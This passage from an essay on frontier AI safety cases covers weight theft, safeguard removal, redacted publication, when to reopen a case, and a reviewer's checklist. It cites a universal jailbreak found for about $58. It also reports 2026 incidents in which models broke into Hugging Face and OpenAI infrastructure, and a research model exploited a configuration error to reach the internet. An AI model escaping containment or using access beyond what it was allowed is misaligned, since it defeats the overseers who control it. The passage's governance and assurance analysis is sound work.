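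A combined case can hide weak security work behind a lot of other evidence. The example by Clymer and colleagues, for instance, has only one sentence about outsiders. Few reviewers can judge both safety and security. Johnson and Kelly explain that safety engineers traditionally assume random failures and a benevolent operator, while security engineers assume an intelligent opponent. They warn that someone trained in only one field can become overconfident about the other. Several major security patches may also arrive in the time it takes to redo a joint analysis.

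Johnson and Kelly prefer separate safety and security work with "synchronisation points", at which the two teams must exchange information about risk. A developer could do this by writing two cases that share a claim. The security case might conclude that criminal gangs have less than a 1% chance a year of copying any checkpoint on a given list. The misuse case would use the same sentence, with the same list and an expiry date. If the security team found a new flaw, it could use the link to see which misuse claims to recheck. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) applies the approach to a case study using requirements from existing standards, though not to an AI model.

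With two linked cases, reviewers can miss risks that neither case covers. The security team may assume that the misuse team is handling contractors who use a helpful-only model, while the misuse team assumes that the security team is. Each case could then look complete to its own reviewer. Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of a proposed separate "pretraining safety case", arguing that splitting the work makes it harder to evaluate the system as a whole. One person should therefore be responsible for the top-level claim about total risk, and one reviewer should read both cases.

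Some developers will ask why the misuse case should mention theft when a security team already covers it. Shah and colleagues treat deployment and security as separate kinds of mitigation, and specialists probably do better work on each. But the misuse team still needs a result from the security team that it can use in a risk estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 0% on whether it matched its risk thresholds with numerical security thresholds. The company had promised to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors and eventually for states, which is too vague to use in such an estimate.

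The remaining design is a misuse case that lists theft as out of scope. This has precedent, since safety and security cases have usually been separate, as Feakins and colleagues point out. A narrow claim with good evidence is also better than a broad one with almost none. But the exclusion doesn't show how much risk it leaves out, and people who quote the conclusion will probably omit the exclusion.

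Safety engineers have become less willing to accept such exclusions. *Security-Informed Safety*, a later paper on smart devices by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, calls a safety demonstration "incomplete and unconvincing unless it considers security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese terms for safety and security, cites similar guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. It also explains that considering safety and security together doesn't require merging them, because a security problem can defeat a safety argument without being a safety problem itself.

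The developer should state the exclusion in the top-level claim, estimate what a copy of the model with its safeguards removed could do, and name the person who has accepted the excluded risk. UK government guidance, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors*, recommends "escalating out-of-scope requirements", which here would mean raising the risk of theft with someone who has authority over the whole company.

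For most developers, two linked cases with one owner are the best choice. A small company whose reviewers understand both subjects could manage with a combined case. Neither approach has a settled template. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, offers a framework because its authors found little guidance on structuring a joint argument.

### Publishing the argument without helping attackers

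Writing all this down creates a security risk. Johnson and Kelly acknowledge that a transparent safety argument gives attackers "a clear blueprint of system weaknesses and attack vectors". A list of every dangerous checkpoint and its location would be especially useful to a thief, so security teams have good reason to resist requests for one.

The developer doesn't have to publish everything it writes. The public version could name the kinds of attacker the case covers, the highest chance of theft it allows and the outside reviewer's verdict. The locations of checkpoints, the methods testers used and any unfixed flaws would stay in the full version. Anthropic already publishes its Risk Reports with redactions. Disclosing that the model's safeguards are easy to remove would do little harm, since research on open-weight models has already shown that this is usually the case.

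Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding a claim that the system does not leak information that unacceptably raises the risk of a successful attack. That claim should also cover the safety case itself. The developer should store the full version as carefully as other sensitive security records, and could show reviewers the most sensitive parts on its own premises. The drawback of secrecy is that the public has to trust the reviewer. That is easier when the reviewer is free to publish a disagreement and hard for the company to replace.

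### Is the effort better spent on jailbreaks?

Jailbreaks happen every day, whereas nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model. FAR.AI's testers found a universal jailbreak for one major model for about $58. A red team that spends time removing safeguards from its own model has less time for the attacks customers are using now. People who want to misuse a model will also tend to choose the easiest route, which at present is often a badly protected hosted model.

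Stein-Perlman ranks the problems the other way round and considers misuse through an API relatively small, with weight theft and misaligned models much larger problems that companies are much less prepared for. Stein-Perlman argues that companies largely know how to prevent API misuse, that people will notice it is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and that in the worst case companies can stop offering their models widely. This is one person's judgement from August 2025, but the point about stopping is strong because a company can't withdraw a stolen copy.

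The number of attacks doesn't reliably indicate total harm, since most jailbreaks cause very little. A developer should spend its next hour or dollar where it expects to reduce total harm the most. If anyone can jailbreak its hosted model for $58, it should probably work on the classifiers. If the hosted model has resisted months of attacks, more jailbreak testing may reduce harm less than finding out who can access the helpful-only version.

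The two kinds of work also compete less than the objection suggests. Security engineers run the attack exercises, and developers already test helpful-only models to measure dangerous capabilities. Much of the extra work is connecting results the company should have anyway.

### When to reopen the case

A branch that few outsiders can check could easily become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a safety argument. They want a safety case to develop with the system from the start. Aircraft are safe to fly, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only one part of the evidence. Many of the decisions that matter most for weight theft also come early, such as what to filter from the training data and where to store checkpoints. The developer should therefore start the branch before training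 and reopen it after any of these events:

- An intruder gets into the developer, a host or a supplier, even if no weights leave.
- A model gets past a barrier that was supposed to contain it.
- The company launches a fine-tuning product, relaxes the terms of an existing one or lets another firm host the model.
- Any widely available model becomes much better at hacking.
- Somebody finds a cheaper way to remove safeguards.
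- The developer trains a more capable checkpoint or a new helpful-only version.
- Many more people get access to internal tools.
- The model's lead over open-weight models turns out to be longer than the case assumed.

Several of these events happened in 2026. OpenAI disclosed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. In September, the company's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, EconoTimes reported. Neither incident was a reported theft of weights, but both provided evidence about barriers that a safety case's claim about theft might rely on.

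Scheduled reviews alone are too slow. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally reviews the framework at least once every 12 months and must update it if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk. The second rule matters more for a safety case because only about five months passed between the announcement of Claude Mythos and the release of an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities of the same kind. That whole change could have happened between two annual reviews.

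A developer can reopen the case without rewriting all of it. A new fine-tuning product affects the fine-tuning claim and the total, but the evidence about theft may still be good. The developer should decide in advance who can reopen the case, how long the recheck may take and what work stops in the meantime. Otherwise people under pressure to launch a product will make those decisions after something has gone wrong.

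### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does the top-level claim cover every copy of the model or only the hosted service? If it covers only the service, who has accepted the risk from other copies?
2. Which attackers does the theft claim cover, and does it apply to the least protected copy that is still dangerous?
3. How many people can use a version without safeguards, and what happened when trusted staff last tried to misuse one?
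4. Who can fine-tune the model, through which companies, and did the red team test the service on the same terms?
5. What chance of removal does the case assume? If it is below 100%, who ran the tests, with what budget, and what did their best attack achieve?
6. What can the model do with its safeguards off, good tools and some training for harm?
7. How high would the chance of theft have to be for the total to exceed the threshold, and does any credible expert think it is that high?
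8. When does each piece of evidence expire, and who can reopen the case before then?
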